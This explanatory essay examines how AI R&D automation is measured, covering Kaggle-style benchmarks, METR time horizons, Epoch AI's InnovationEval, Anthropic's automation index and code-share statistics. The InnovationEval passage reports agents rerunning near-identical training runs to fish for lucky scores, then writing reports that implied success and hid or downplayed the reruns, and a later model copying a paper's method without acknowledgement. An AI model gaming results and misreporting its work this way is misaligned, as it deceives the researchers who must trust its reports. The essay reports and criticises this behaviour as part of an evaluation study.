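Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions, selected from 586. One of the easier ones is to tell whether a small aerial photograph shows a cactus. The agent gets a description, labelled photographs and 24 hours on a machine with one GPU, then submits predictions for photographs without labels. The grader compares the agent's accuracy with the leaderboard of the original competition. The main score is the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal, which in a competition with 1,000 or more teams means finishing in the top 10%.

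At launch, the best agent won medals in 16.9% of attempts. It combined OpenAI's model o1-preview with AIDE, a program written for Kaggle competitions that keeps asking the model for improvements until time runs out. The choice of program strongly affected the results. Another model, GPT-4o, won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose programs.

By November 2026 the best score was more than four times as high. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% in 24 hours, equal to the previous best, and 76.0% in 48 hours. The agent, developed at Google, first lists the problems that seem to be limiting the result, then tests possible fixes one at a time, much as Hugging Face's team did in its ablations.

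The public code page for OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* lists four competitions whose files reveal the answers. In a competition about requests for free pizza, for example, one field reveals whether the request succeeded. The top entry on the leaderboard in early 2026 scored 77.8%, but its developers had disclosed that it used leaked answers. The best entry without such a disclosure scored 61.3%. The four competitions are worth at most 5.3 points, so those leaks can't explain the whole 16.5-point gap.

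Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the cactus competition as an example. Because 150 teams have a perfect score of 1.0, an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. In the study's experiments on 17 of the competitions, agents won no medals in nine and won 17 of their 31 golds in a single one. One agent won twice as many golds as another but ranked 10 percentile points lower on average. The average percentile is a better measure of progress, though few developers report it first.

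### Research problems against the clock

METR released RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven open-ended research problems, in November 2024. On each problem, people and agents start from the same working solution, with the same GPUs and a way to score their progress. In one, they start with a script that fine-tunes a language model and try to make the script run as fast as possible without changing the result. The starting solution counts as 0 and a strong reference solution as 1, so scores on different problems can be averaged.

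METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. When agents and experts each had two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high. The agents could try many things quickly, but they gained less from extra time than the experts did.

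Google now has an internal RE-Bench with 74 realistic tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scored about 50% on it and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 27%, so unlike most public tests, it still has plenty of room to measure further progress. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI R&D, although some components are being automated with people still involved.

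Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model, asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup. A company's production code leaves far less room because engineers have already tuned it. The comparisons with the earlier model and with the human are more informative because the models and the human all started from the same code.

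### Replicating papers

OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, asks agents to replicate 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference. One of the papers presents a way to make an image model resist deliberately altered pictures. The agent reads the paper, writes all the code from scratch and runs the experiments. It may not use the original authors' code.

OpenAI and those authors broke the 20 replications into 8,316 small pass-or-fail items. Some items test whether the code implements a particular step, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. A language model grades them, and the score is a weighted average. At launch, the best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, doctoral students in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while the best OpenAI model reached 26.6%. All these agents are now long out of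 date.

Partial credit makes the scores hard to interpret, because an agent can earn many points for code that would never have produced the paper's main result.

CORE-Bench is easier because the agent gets the paper's code and data and only has to make everything run again. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum in fifteen months.

### How long a task AI can complete

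METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different kinds on one scale, the time a skilled person needs. One task, which takes people about an hour, is to write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. Another takes eight hours and involves writing GPU code to make a financial simulation 30 times faster. METR times people on the tasks, runs each model on them several times and fits a curve:

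p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, which METR described as near the limit of what its tasks can measure. These figures are the time that a person new to the problem would need. In METR's original study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. The model may take much less or more time than a person, although Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least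 16 hours.

The RE-Bench problems count as eight-hour tasks in this collection, so they are probably no longer much of a challenge either. Scoring has also become harder. METR (2026) says its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how it handled the runs. OpenAI had to approve the text of this evaluation before METR could publish it.

| Test | Earlier result | Latest result | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
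| SWE-bench (fixing real software bugs) | Low single digits | Near the maximum within two years | None |
| CORE-Bench | About 20% in 2024 | Near the maximum fifteen months later | None |
| METR time horizon | 4 minutes in March 2024 | At least 16 hours in spring 2026 | Almost none without new tasks |
| MLE-bench | 16.9% in October 2024 | 70.7% (24 hours) or 76.0% (48 hours) in November 2026 | Some, but several tasks are flawed |

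### Choosing the next step

All these tests set the goal in advance. Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026 in which the researcher had taken a detour, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. Various models were given the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

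These were moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Pooling the two sets would give Mythos Preview roughly 42%, but nobody knows how often researchers go wrong, so the pooled figure means little either. The judge is also a Claude model. The rise from 51% to 64% on the same moments is decent evidence that models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that they choose better than researchers.

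### A hidden innovation

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is the most demanding of the recent tests because the agent has to come up with the idea as well as carry it out. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could find something as good as the method in a recent human-written paper they had never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of improving a language model after pretraining. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model often learns only whether its answer was right. With SDPO, it rereads its attempt together with feedback, such as an error message, and then trains towards the predictions it makes with that feedback.

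Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access. Each agent had to propose ideas, implement them, analyse the results and continue until it succeeded or gave up. The score is the share of SDPO's gain over the baseline that the agent achieved. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, a method that scored 51.5 would get 15%.

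The best result was 15%, comparing scores after similar training times and excluding gains that Epoch AI ruled out of scope. On a more generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would get 35%, but it made training much slower and seems to be copied from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless wrote reports implying that they had succeeded. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so that even a useless method would eventually get a lucky score. Both recognised in their logs that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the agents' methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye had to check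 every result themselves, which took some of the labour that an automated researcher is supposed to save.

By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly copying SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the paper's score when Epoch AI gave it the text, so having the idea is not the only difficulty.

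Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one paper. SDPO was also a hard target, because it is a published success and most human projects never produce one. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours. The misleading reports are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on how difficult the target was.

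Other tests of invention give similar results, though mostly with models from 2025. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 beat the baselines it was given in only 1 of 15 complete runs. *InnoGym* (Zhang, 2026) reports that some agents find novel approaches, but that these are too unreliable to gain much. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, 2026) reports that models did well on research that consists mainly of coding. They did badly at designing algorithms and making decisions over long periods, partly because they were impatient and managed resources poorly.

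Agents have done far better on some open-ended problems with a clear score. In April 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

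In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements held up on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, so they weren't just tricks for raising the score. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

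Each training run in that study took about 30 minutes on one GPU, so an agent could try many methods. Post-training experiments like those in InnovationEval probably allow far fewer attempts, and InnovationEval's baseline was already strong. Agents seem to do best when experiments are quick, the score is clear and there is a lot of room for improvement.

### Papers written by AI

Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist in August 2024. The system proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes a paper, all for about $15. In early 2025 the computer scientist Joeran Beel and two colleagues tested it independently. Coding errors made 42% of its experiments fail. It also presented well-known techniques as new, and some manuscripts contained invented numbers or placeholder text.

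A second version searches over many branches of experiments. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, Sakana AI submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana AI judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard.

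That was an impressive result for its time, but reviewers mostly judge the written paper and rarely rerun the experiments. InnovationEval shows how much they could miss, since an agent that repeats a useless method until it gets a lucky score, then leaves out the repeats, can produce a convincing paper. Whether a method works when somebody else tries it is therefore a more useful measure of automation than whether the paper gets accepted.

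### Why a pass rate is not an automation share

An agent that wins medals in 70% of Kaggle competitions has not automated 70% of machine learning engineering. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the competitions in their benchmark have clear problem statements, clean data and clear metrics, whereas real AI R&D often includes working out the dataset and the metric. For instance, Hugging Face's team had to decide whether to adopt document masking after a near-tie, and no automatic grader could have settled that choice.

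Test designers also prepare the machine, the data and the software. Even impressive work outside a test can start from a good deal of preparation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a brief prompt to find the training settings, choose the GPUs and run the post-training script. That would have taken an engineer considerable time, but it is a much smaller job than working out how to post-train a model.

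Contamination can make a test easier than it looks, and most winning solutions to old Kaggle competitions are public. When MLE-bench launched, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues found no sign that this helped GPT-4o, which scored 8.5% with the original competition descriptions and 8.4% with disguised ones, but they did not rule out an effect on later models. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) warns that the lessons agents draw on from past competitions can include the solution to the very task being tested. Concern about this is one reason the MLE-bench leaderboard has stopped taking new entries. Pro² Agent searches the web and research papers for candidate solutions, as a good engineer would, but for a competition from years ago this is hard to distinguish from looking up the answer.

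Several attempts also raise the score. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, when c of n recorded attempts did, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. MLE-bench averages this over all 75 competitions. The score for o1-preview rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. If its chance had been 16.9% in every competition, eight attempts would have brought a medal in 77% of them. So it won repeatedly in some competitions and almost never in others, and extra attempts did little for the hard ones.

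*ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that its agent won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of the 75 competitions (72%). The paper rightly distinguishes this from the average success rate per run. The difference matters because a user with three results and no answer key doesn't know which one would win a medal.

Finally, work can pass every automatic test and still not be ready to use. In August 2025 METR published a study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to merge, because it lacked documentation or proper tests or was poorly written. The code that passed still needed about half an hour of further work.

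In March 2026 METR reported a larger study, in which maintainers reviewed AI-written bug fixes that had passed SWE-bench. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human fixes. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejected share is probably lower now. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

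The invented team from earlier spent 200 of its 400 weekly hours on coding. Suppose an agent passes tests on 70% of the coding tasks, and half of the work that passes is usable. If people redo everything else, and all tasks take equally long, the agent saves 70 hours, which is 35% of coding time and 17.5% of the week. In the original example, AI saved the team 150 hours, or 75% of coding time, because people guided it and corrected its mistakes instead of starting again. A pass rate can therefore overstate or understate the share of coding time that AI saves. A company learns more from how often agents succeed at its own work, which it can measure from its agent logs.

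### What the tests leave out

The tests cover the stages of Owen's research cycle very unevenly.

| Stage | Tests that cover it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Studying other work | PaperBench, CORE-Bench | Deciding which papers matter |
| Creating hypotheses | InnovationEval, ResearchGym | Choosing which problem to work on |
| Designing experiments | RE-Bench, InnovationEval | Dividing compute between competing projects |
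| Coding and running | All of them | Runs that last weeks on hundreds of GPUs |
| Analysing results | InnovationEval, Anthropic's next-step test | Decisions whose outcome takes months to appear |
| Communicating | PaperBench not at all, AI Scientist reviews in part | Whether colleagues can rely on what they are told |

All of these benchmarks include coding because it is the easiest stage to grade. None of them requires an agent to decide what a team should work on next quarter or which of two projects gets the GPUs. Those decisions are hard to grade because finding out whether a research direction was right can take a year and cost a lot of money, and nobody can rerun the year with the other choice.

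The benchmarks also leave out long training runs. SmolLM3's random-seed bug showed up after a trillion tokens, when the loss looked normal but the model was doing worse on benchmarks than its predecessor had. Testing whether agents can catch such a bug during training would need hundreds of GPUs for days, although designers could presumably give agents the logs of an old run and ask what was wrong with it.

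### An early signal all the same

Toner and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks are insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI R&D, but that better indicators would be valuable. The record so far supports both conclusions. In October 2024, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues noted that SWE-bench scores were rising steadily and predicted that MLE-bench scores might do the same. Four months later, Claude still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. Anyone who took the scores seriously had more than a year's warning before that figure passed 80%, but could not have predicted from them when it would do so or how much faster the research would go.

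Trends are more useful than single scores for this purpose, as long as the tasks, budget and grading stay the same. Anthropic's repeated speedup test meets most of these conditions. Epoch AI plans to expand InnovationEval, but it will be harder to repeat because each round needs a good paper newer than the models' training data. The first one was out of date before the results were published.

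## Listing the tasks and rating each one

Benchmarks cover only tasks that somebody has turned into a test. A company can also list the work its researchers do, including work that can't be tested, and rate how much of each task AI does. Anthropic did this in 2026 and concluded that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from almost nothing six months earlier. The rise is probably real, but the 26% depends heavily on where you draw the line between two neighbouring ratings.

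### Jobs as lists of tasks

Economists usually study automation task by task, because machines rarely take over a whole job at once. In the United States the standard tool is O*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks each involves. Researchers estimate which of these tasks AI can do, then add up the results for each occupation. For example, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that 49% of jobs can use AI in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025.

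The cut-off of a quarter and the equal weighting of tasks are both choices. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic instead weighted each task by how often Claude succeeds at it and how important it is to the job. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* describes another measure, "observed exposure", which gives more weight to full automation than to assistance.

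O*NET is too coarse for AI R&D. Epoch AI points out that the closest occupation is probably "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything Hugging Face's team did for SmolLM3, from switching on document masking to tracking down the random-seed bug. An agent that could switch on document masking but not track down the bug would have automated an unknown fraction of that one task.

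### Epoch AI's list

In June 2026 three researchers at Epoch AI proposed a similar list for AI R&D alone. It divides the research cycle into six phases, the phases into parts, and the parts into more than sixty tasks. The three parts of the "Run" phase are monitoring runs, keeping the computer cluster working, and keeping the models that customers use available. SmolLM3's random-seed bug would come under monitoring runs, and its overloaded storage under keeping the cluster working.

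The researchers also considered arranging the list by stage of training, but then tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared several times. They compiled the list from published work and brainstorming, and rated each task themselves. They call the ratings "quite subjective" and ask readers for corrections. They warn that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

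The ratings run from 0 to 5. The table applies them to one job, repairing a data pipeline that failed overnight. A data pipeline is a chain of programs that prepares data, such as text for training. The AL4 example is Anthropic's own, as reported by 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. The other examples are illustrations.

| Level | What AI does | Repairing the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
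| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer reads the logs, finds the cause, writes a fix and reruns the pipeline. |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, ideas or polishing text, without changing how people work | The engineer asks AI what an error message means, then does the repair alone. |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | The engineer finds the cause, asks AI for a few lines of code and checks each one. |
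| AL3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together | AI searches the logs and suggests two causes. The engineer picks one, has AI write the fix and decides when to rerun the pipeline. |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer hands over the failure report and asks for a fix. AI finds the cause, writes and tests the fix, handles new problems, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. |
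| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the failure and repairs it. The engineer may read about it later. |

The ends of the scale are fairly clear, but AL3 and AL4 are harder to tell apart. Suppose the engineer asks for a fix and interrupts once to say that the real problem is in another file. One rater could call that a correction (AL4), and another could call it close direction (AL3). A category of tasks is even harder to rate than a single task, because AI may lead the repair of routine failures while people handle unusual ones.

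AI can also get a "leads" rating on a task without deciding where research should go. For example, it can lead the repair of a pipeline without having any say in what the pipeline is for. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the move from "collaborates" to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as where to take AI research, but the scale doesn't require that.

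### How Anthropic built its index

Epoch AI's researchers rated the tasks from outside the companies. Anthropic could look at its own records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, applies the same scale in an "R&D Automation Index". The company built it in five steps:

1. In each week of July, it picked a random 20% of its staff.
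2. Claude went through their work records, Slack messages and other documents, and extracted about 15,000 tasks.
3. Anthropic grouped the tasks into categories and froze the list, so that later measurements would cover the same work.
4. A Claude agent gathered evidence on how people did this work and how much AI contributed.
5. A separate Claude read the evidence and assigned the levels.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the list's 542 categories form several layers, so they are not all separate kinds of work. The most detailed layer has 378 task categories, which is still about six times the number of tasks on Epoch AI's list. Each of the 378 has an average of 40 sampled tasks.

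Building the list from what people did is better than brainstorming it. Random selection keeps the most enthusiastic users of AI from dominating the sample. Freezing the list also prevents changes in the mix of work from affecting the automated share.

A task list built from written records misses work that nobody wrote down. For example, two researchers might decide over lunch to drop an experiment, and that may be the most important decision of the week. A sample from one month may also miss rare tasks, such as choosing the architecture of the next large model. People probably do most of this work, so omitting it would overstate the automated share.

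### The results

By August 2026, AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. So roughly 65% was at AL3, one level below what counts as AI-led.

The increase since February looks dramatic partly because the share counts only work that has reached AL4. If much of the work was already close to AL4 in February, a moderate improvement in Claude could have raised a quarter of it to that level within months. For the same reason, the share could double quickly without a sudden change in what the models can do.

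The 26% also doesn't mean that people spend 26% less time on research. Supervising and correcting an agent takes time, and AI can save many hours on work that stays at AL3.

The list contains no work at AL5. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic drew the list from its staff's records, and staff may have stopped mentioning tasks that AI had completely taken over before July.

The index depends on more than Claude's capabilities. Anthropic expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down AI development. For example, a rule that engineers must direct every step of a repair would move repairs from AL4 back to AL3, even if the models stayed the same.

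### Why agreement within one level is weak support

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. The ratings matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Ratings from two staff members matched exactly only 35% of the time.

The 97% agreement within one level doesn't show that raters agree on how much of the work AI leads, because most of the work is at AL3 or AL4, which are only one level apart. For example, with 26% of the work rated AL4, 65% AL3 and 9% AL2, one rater could move all the AL4 work down to AL3 and report that AI leads none of it, while another could move all the AL3 work up to AL4 and report that AI leads 91%. Both would be within one level of Claude on every task.

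With this mix of levels, someone who rated every task AL3 without looking at it would match Claude exactly 65% of the time, compared with 59% for Anthropic's staff, and would always be within one level. The tasks that staff rated may have had a wider spread of levels, which would make the 59% more impressive. Readers need to know how the ratings in that comparison were distributed to judge it.

Smaller disagreements also matter. Claude and the staff were exactly one level apart 38% of the time (97% minus 59%), so the last two rows of the table use that figure.

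| Change to the ratings | Share that AI leads |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| A tenth of AL4 work moves down to AL3 | 23% |
| A tenth of AL3 work moves up to AL4 | 32.5% |
| Both of these | 30% |
| 38% of AL4 work moves down to AL3 | 16% |
| 38% of AL3 work moves up to AL4 | 51% |

The last two rows are extreme because they assume that Claude is always wrong, and always in the same direction. But random errors wouldn't cancel out, because there is much more work at AL3 than at AL4, so the same error rate moves more work up than down. If AI really led 21% of the work, with 70% at AL3, and Claude confused the two levels 10% of the time, about 2 points would move down and 7 would move up. The index would then be 26%.

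Staff agreed with Claude more often than with each other, which can happen if Claude tends to choose the most common answer and individuals differ from it in different ways. But that explains only part of the gap. Suppose each person picks Claude's level 59% of the time, the level above 19% of the time and the level below 19% of the time. Two such people would match 0.59² + 0.19² + 0.19² = 42% of the time, and an uneven split between the levels above and below would only raise that figure. Staff actually matched each other 35% of the time, which suggests that the sample was small or that the two comparisons involved different people or tasks.

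Two people inside the company agree on a level only a third of the time, so the definitions are probably too loose to support a precise percentage. 吕 reports that Anthropic concedes the boundary between collaborating and leading is subjective. It would help if Anthropic published how often Claude and the staff agreed on whether a task is at AL4, the question behind the headline 26%, and which of them gave the higher rating when they disagreed. The 26% would be much more credible if, in disagreements over tasks near the AL4 threshold, Claude and the staff each gave the higher rating equally often.

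### Who makes the decisions at AL3

Clearer definitions might not be enough, because the boundary depends on who makes the decisions, and people can make decisions in name only. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For judgement calls with more than one reasonable answer, the researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. If a call had two options, they would have chosen the assigned one about half the time had the agent had no influence.

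Work like this could easily count as AL3 on Epoch AI's scale because a person considered the options and picked one, even though the agent's preference largely determined the result. In the pipeline example, an engineer who nearly always picks the cause the AI lists first contributes little more than one who approves the finished repair.

So the 26% could understate how much AI influences decisions. But the trial doesn't show that people would follow bad advice as readily. When several answers are reasonable, accepting the agent's suggestion is a sensible way to save time. Raters would learn more from how often people overruled the agent, and whether they had good reason to, than from the formal division of roles.

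### One set of ratings, several percentages

Anthropic calls its 26% figure a share of AI R&D work, but there are several ways to measure work. If each of the 378 most detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 categories, and changing the ratings of four would move the total by about a percentage point.

Weighting the categories differently changes the share even if the ratings stay the same. If we weight categories by the human hours spent on them, and each of the 98 AI-led categories takes half as much time as each of the others because staff hand most of that work over, the share falls to 15%. If we weight them by number of tasks, and each AI-led category contains twice as many tasks as each of the others because agents have made tasks so easy to start, the share rises to 41%.

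The automation share also depends on how much credit each level gets. The headline figure gives full credit for work at AL4 and none for work at AL3. If each step on the scale added a fifth of full credit, so that AL3 got 60% and AL4 got 80%, the same ratings would give a share of about 63%. Counting all work at AL3 or above gives over 90%, and counting only AL5 gives zero. The 63% figure would be less sensitive to confusion between AL3 and AL4, since moving a tenth of AL3 work up to AL4 would add only 1.3 points. But it is hard to interpret, because nobody has shown that the steps are equally large. Publishing the share of work at every level is simpler and lets readers choose their own cut-off.

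### Claude rating Claude

Claude extracted the tasks, gathered the evidence and assigned the levels, so one model's tendencies could affect every stage. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that language models used as judges may give higher scores to related models, and that they can also favour longer answers and miss incorrect ones. Google's warning is mainly about judging quality, whereas Anthropic's judge has to work out who did what, so the bias may be weaker or even reversed here.

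The records may be a bigger problem than the judge, because agents write many of the records of their own work. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, two leading models wrote reports implying successes they hadn't achieved. If an agent confidently reports a repair that an engineer then spent the afternoon fixing, a Claude that reads the report may still rate the repair AL4. Having a separate Claude assign the level provides only limited protection, because two copies of Claude presumably make many of the same mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting the opinions of judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

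The comparison with staff is Anthropic's best answer to this objection, despite its limits, because the people who did the work know what the records leave out. A stronger test would give the same evidence to a model from another company and ask the people who did the work to rate it without seeing Claude's answer. Outsiders may be able to run such tests, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access.

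IT之家 reports that Anthropic calls its measures prototypes and says that comparisons between laboratories need a common method and independent checks. Anthropic published its method partly so that other companies could use it, and OpenAI has used Epoch AI's list to classify the work of its agents. But a shared list doesn't make results comparable if each company's own model does the rating. If a second company had the same mix of work as Anthropic but its model had a slightly lower threshold for choosing AL4, it would report 32.5% instead of Anthropic's 26% and appear further ahead.

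### When the list gets old

The frozen list describes Anthropic's work in July 2026, and that work is changing quickly. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring their pipelines.

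Some of this work was probably on the July list already, but its share of the week may be much larger in a year. Suppose AI then leads half of the work on the frozen list, and people lead all of the new work, which makes up a quarter of the total. The index would be 50%, but AI would lead only 37.5% of the company's work. If AI led all of the new work instead, its share would be 62.5%.

The July list has the opposite problem when applied to February, because it may include work that people took up only once AI had made it quick. A list drawn up in February might therefore show a different rise, but it would have to differ greatly from the July list to make the change from under 1% to 26% a small one.

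Statisticians who measure consumer prices face the same difficulty and replace their basket of goods from time to time. Anthropic could sample a new list of tasks every six months and rate both the old and new lists in the month it switches. If the old list gave 60% that month and the new one 50%, readers would know the ten-point drop came from the change of list, not from people taking work back.

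## Reading code counts and agent logs

Anthropic built its index by extracting thousands of tasks and having Claude rate them. Code counts and agent logs are easier to get, because a company's software already records every change to the codebase and most sessions with agents. They also cover real work, including tasks that nobody would turn into a benchmark. But they mostly measure activity, so using them to estimate how much of the research AI does requires several assumptions.

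### Who wrote the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, and Google puts AI's share of its new code at 75%. A company calculates a share like Anthropic's by counting the lines added to its codebase over some period and working out what percentage it can trace to an AI tool.

Anthropic counts only lines merged into production, and admits that its tracing has gaps. The lines it can't attribute to Claude also include some that ordinary software generated. If Claude wrote 800 of 1,000 merged lines, people wrote 100 and such software generated 100, Claude's share would be 80% but the human share would be only 10%. The company's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Researchers write a lot of such code, so the higher figure may describe them better, though it is only an estimate.

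Tracing a line of code shows what produced the text, but not who worked out what it should do. Claude's share rises whether an engineer spends a morning explaining a design to Claude or types "fix this". The share is also approaching its limit of 100%. According to Kwa, AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output then more than tripled in two quarters, while the AI share couldn't have doubled because it was already above half.

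### Google's 75% and 11.9%

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of code changes that agents submitted on their own. In September 2026, that share was 11.9%.

If those changes were of average size and AI wrote all of them, they would account for about 12 of the 75 percentage points. People would have submitted the AI-written code that makes up the other 63. A line can count towards the 75% even if AI only assisted (AL2 on Epoch AI's scale), for example by completing a function that an engineer had started. A change that an agent submits on its own is probably closer to AL4.

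The comparison is rough because one figure counts code and the other counts changes, and they may cover different months and teams. Counting changes also gives a corrected comment the same weight as a new training method. Still, the 11.9% figure is more useful for judging automation, and comparable figures from Anthropic and OpenAI would help.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that Google DeepMind's agents now control part of the company's compute and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. The company hasn't disclosed how much. That figure would be useful because allocating compute is one of the decisions that code counts miss.

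### What eight times as much code is worth

In a note for METR in July 2026, Kwa works out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person implies for uplift. The simplest of the models treats research output as a weighted product of code and everything else, with the old shares of time as weights. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI speeds up nothing else, then

uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

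The answer might depend on how easily extra code can replace other research work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The formula above assumes σ is 1. For other values, Kwa calculated how much faster coding must have become if researchers who divide their time sensibly now produce eight times as much code.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
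|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a good replacement for other work, researchers spend more hours coding, so the extra hours explain some of the eightfold rise and AI must have sped up coding by less. If code is a poor replacement, researchers move to other work, so AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce the same rise.

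The choice of σ makes little difference only when code output has risen by a factor near eight. If output rose 30-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of about 3.5 with σ at 0.5 and about 8.5 with σ at 2. Kwa's naive extrapolation already puts Anthropic's output at more than tenfold by the end of June, so the method may soon become less reliable.

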